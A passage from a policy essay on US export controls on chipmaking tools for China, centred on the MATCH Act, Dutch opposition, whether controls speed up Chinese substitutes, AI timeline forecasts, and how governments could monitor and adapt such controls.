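The sponsors soon scaled the bill back, but Freifeld reported for Reuters on April 16 that it still restricted immersion machines for all of China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 36 to 8 on April 22, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The substitute text that went before the committee (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) allows 90 days for the first list and requires a new one every year for five years.

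Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. The House approved its version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip bills for the final package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed for three export-control bills. The MATCH Act's place in the package is still uncertain. On December 8, IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the act too broad and thought it could slip to 2027 unless Congress amended it in time (*U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

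The Netherlands is trying to stop the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's sales. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that his country "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, then announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*).

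The ban on servicing could matter more than the ban on sales. Toolmakers keep staff at chip factories full time to calibrate machines and replace parts, and ChinaTalk cites experts who think the machines would be unusable within a year without those staff. But ChinaTalk doubts the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who service ASML and Tokyo Electron machines in China are Chinese, and could stay and work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers in DUV machines wear out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. A Beijing company might make substitutes, but nobody seems to know how well they would work.

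### Volume matters more than a first machine

Announcements of a first Chinese machine or chip matter little for a policy meant to keep a lead in computing power, though much of the alarm about Chinese chips follows them. ASML took 13 years to get from demonstration EUV machines to commercial use, and the AI Futures Project thinks China could want more than 100 EUV machines a year. SMIC was making 7 nm chips by 2022, but Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 is still about 4 percent of Nvidia's.

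The best reply is that some policies fail at much lower volumes. One percent of Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 8,800 H100s, enough for 550 sets at the proposed limit of 16 H100s. Run together at full efficiency, the same chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, the American reporting threshold of 2023, in just over four months. A diversion of this size would not show up in a comparison of national output, but it could defeat an agreement to stop large training runs.

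Such an agreement may still be possible despite Chinese chipmaking. If China joined, inspectors could count chips at SMIC as they would at TSMC. The danger is a factory they do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten claim that nobody can make frontier AI chips in a covert factory, which is a narrower claim than that China cannot make them, and probably a safer one. A chip factory gives investigators more to find than a centrifuge plant does, because it needs hundreds of specialized tools and a steady supply of parts and chemicals. A centrifuge plant fits in an ordinary building and can use machines that its owners made themselves.

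### Whether denial speeds up the rival

Export controls give a rival a reason to build its own tools and give its toolmakers customers. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Dutch legislators made a version of this argument, warning that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect. ASML, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, has said much the same.

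Chinese toolmakers' sales support the argument about customers. The lithography company SMEE finished a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011 but has sold almost none, because chipmakers could buy better ones from ASML. Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools were closer in quality to foreign ones, and they have sold very well since the controls began. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying new ASML immersion machines, but some other factories in China can still import one model capable of 7 nm, the NXT:1980Di. The MATCH Act would block those imports too, giving Chinese chipmakers a much stronger reason to make domestic machines work.

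Defenders of export controls reply that China was going to develop its own lithography machines anyway, since its efforts began years before the main American restrictions. That is good evidence that the controls didn't create China's motive, but weaker evidence that Chinese toolmakers would have found customers without them, since two decades of official ambition had not persuaded Chinese factories to use Chinese machines.

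A better reply to the argument that controls speed China up is that they can also hold back Chinese substitutes. A Chinese lithography company needs foreign parts, and a factory testing its machine at an advanced node needs good tools for the other steps. The MATCH Act as introduced would restrict supplies to Chinese toolmakers as well as chipmakers. ChinaTalk considers the argument weak overall and thinks that losing ASML's machines could stop advanced Chinese chipmaking for some years. It takes the risk of speeding China up more seriously for etching and deposition, where Chinese tools are already at or near the level advanced chips require.

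Both effects are probably real, and which is larger depends on how far ahead the government is planning. Suppose controls cut a rival's chip supply immediately but lead it to build its first competitive machine in 10 years instead of 15. A government planning three or seven years ahead benefits from the controls, but one planning 15 years ahead loses the last five years of protection.

### If transformative AI arrives soon

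A chokepoint that lasts only a few years may be enough if the decisive period is short. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The project's forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. On that timetable, even the two-year chokepoint in the planning example would last until after such AI arrived.

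But these forecasts are a poor argument for controls on chipmaking tools, because such controls take too long to work. If the MATCH Act became law at the end of 2026, the allies' 150-day deadline would fall in late May 2027, or late August with the extension. SMIC would still have its existing machines, and any shortage of spare parts would take months to reduce its output. Restrictions on finished chips and high-bandwidth memory would affect Chinese developers sooner. Even the Chip Security Act has some deadlines that Rehman complains are "longer than my AI timelines," and it would allow a year before exported chips needed a security mechanism.

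The forecast also leaves a 35 to 65 percent chance that such AI does not arrive before 2028. In that case, a government that planned only for the early date would have used up much of the leverage from its chokepoint and given its rival several years' notice before the period it most wanted to cover.

Using chips to slow AI down raises a further difficulty, because the AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown. An agreement that delayed powerful AI by ten years would need the chokepoint to last ten years longer. Early arrival therefore strengthens the case for using chips to stay ahead, but not for using them to slow AI down.

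### AI as an aid to imitation

AI might make a short chokepoint sufficient, but it could also help end the chokepoint sooner. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and the AI Futures Project thinks today's coding agents could already help a company write them. Better simulation could replace some physical tests, and automated laboratories could run the remaining ones faster. AI could also help a toolmaker learn from the data its first machines produce.

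Physical work limits the gain. If AI can speed up a share s of a project by a factor of k, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

new time ÷ old time = (1 − s) + s ÷ k

Suppose software and simulation take up 40 percent of a ten-year project and AI does them ten times faster. The project still takes 6.4 years, and it would take 6 years even if that part took no time at all. To get below 6 years, AI would have to speed up the experiments too. If it also halved the time for everything else, the project would take 3.4 years. These shares are invented, since nobody has measured how a lithography project divides its time.

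Incumbents can use AI too, and American companies have far more chips to run it on. This is a strong defense of a policy that depends on relative capability, because ASML and TSMC may advance as fast as their rivals. It doesn't help a policy that depends on the rival having no advanced chips of its own, because progress at ASML would not stop a Chinese chipmaking machine from working.

The AI Futures Project's lithography dates of 2032 to 2044 are based on how quickly ASML developed its machines without help from AI. The project also forecasts that AI will match the best human researchers in 2027. A planner who accepts that forecast should expect the lithography dates to move earlier, though perhaps not by much if experiments remain slow. It would be inconsistent to argue that a short chokepoint is enough because advanced AI will arrive early, and then assume that the chokepoint will last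 until 2040.

### A durable lead, or hubris

Epoch AI makes the most detailed case that the American lead in chips will last. It expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. By its figures, the gap in on-paper performance per chip will grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. The stacked chips Nvidia plans for 2028 would fit over 500 million transistors above each square millimeter, compared with 137 million on the SMIC process Huawei would use. The case is strong because China would have to overcome several shortages at once, including memory and better lithography machines, and fixing one would not fix the others.

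*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specializes in China, warns against treating this as a lasting victory. The firm thinks many people in Washington believe the United States can "lock in" its advantage through chips, cloud computing and leading models. It calls this belief hubris because it rests on the parts of the industry where America happens to be strong today.

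Rhodium divides AI into eight layers, from raw materials and energy to connected devices and applications. It scores China and a group it calls the G7+ from 0 to 4 on each layer, based on market share. The G7+ includes Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands as well as the United States, because much of the American lead belongs to allies. China has clear weaknesses, but Rhodium considers it the only country with a credible path to supplying nearly everything itself.

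It also argues that the controls changed China's goals. With chips scarce, China has concentrated on cheap models that anyone can download and on putting AI into factories and devices. An official 2025 plan aims for AI agents and devices to reach 70 percent of the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though Rhodium finds the targets vague. This strategy can succeed with far less computing power than a race to build the most capable model would require.

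Rhodium accepts that the controls work in the short run. It says they still hold China's total computing power far below America's, and that Chinese developers name this as a main constraint. So it mostly agrees with Epoch AI about the next few years. But Epoch AI's forecast covers chips and ends in 2030, while Rhodium asks who will be ahead in 2035, when robots and other connected devices may matter more.

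Its most important point for chip policy is that China also has chokepoints. China dominates the supply of critical minerals, magnets and batteries, and could withhold them if Washington tightened its controls. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing had already protested the July plan to add the MATCH Act and two other bills to the defense bill. A chokepoint against China can therefore end without any Chinese technical success, because the United States trades it away or an ally stops enforcing it. President Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200 shows how quickly an American president can loosen a control.

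ChinaTalk compares the MATCH Act to a dispute in 1982, when President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act is less likely to end that way, because the Europeans saw the pipeline as a matter of national security, while ASML's sales to China are a commercial interest. The distinction is fair, but the Dutch government's efforts in December suggest that it considers those sales worth a serious quarrel. As a remedy, Rhodium proposes that allies pool their markets and production, which would be harder if the United States had just overruled some of them.

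### Planning for a second supplier

Governments can make these policies less dependent on one guess about a rival.

The claim that "China is 10 to 15 years behind" cannot guide a policy with a deadline, which needs a forecast with dates and quantities. A more useful question is how likely Chinese-made immersion machines are to print 10,000 wafers a month at 7 nm before January 2032. The question needs careful wording. The AI Futures Project criticizes a Metaculus question about a "fully functional" Chinese EUV machine because one prototype could meet that description many years before volume production. Anyone proposing a policy could give two dates, the one they expect and the earliest they consider realistic, and design the policy around the earlier one.

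The Commerce Department runs the export controls, so it should not be the only body that estimates whether they are working. Congress could pay two or more outside groups with no stake in the answer to forecast the same questions every year, and publish their scores. It could also ask one group how likely the lead is to last until a given date and another how likely it is to end by then. If the two answers add up to much more than 100 percent, as they did in Friedman's survey of security officials, the wording of the question is affecting the estimate.

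The AI Futures Project advises paying little attention to announcements and watching whether Chinese chipmakers put domestic machines into regular use. Suppliers also matter, because a Chinese EUV machine that still needed Japanese photoresist would move the chokepoint to photoresist rather than remove it. Official plans can also serve as a test. A group of Chinese academics and chip executives has proposed targets for the five-year plan running to 2030, including stable production at 14 nm and a trial 7 nm line that uses only Chinese equipment. A working trial line by then would suggest that volume production might follow in the early 2030s, at the early end of the forecast.

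Some rules do not depend on who made the chip. A requirement to report large training runs can apply to any developer, whether it uses Nvidia's chips or Huawei's. Inspectors can look for large data centers using electricity and cooling demand as well as sales records. Sastry and colleagues recommended that governments periodically revisit the list of controlled technology, and the American study of supercomputers similarly advised yearly reviews in 1995. For the MATCH Act, this would mean checking each year what China makes, instead of relying on what it made when the Act became law.

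Safeguards inside chips are the hardest to adapt because they work only if every important manufacturer installs them. Audits of data centers avoid this weakness if the host country admits inspectors. Rehman notes that the Chip Security Act would allow "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a data center that knew the date could move chips out beforehand.
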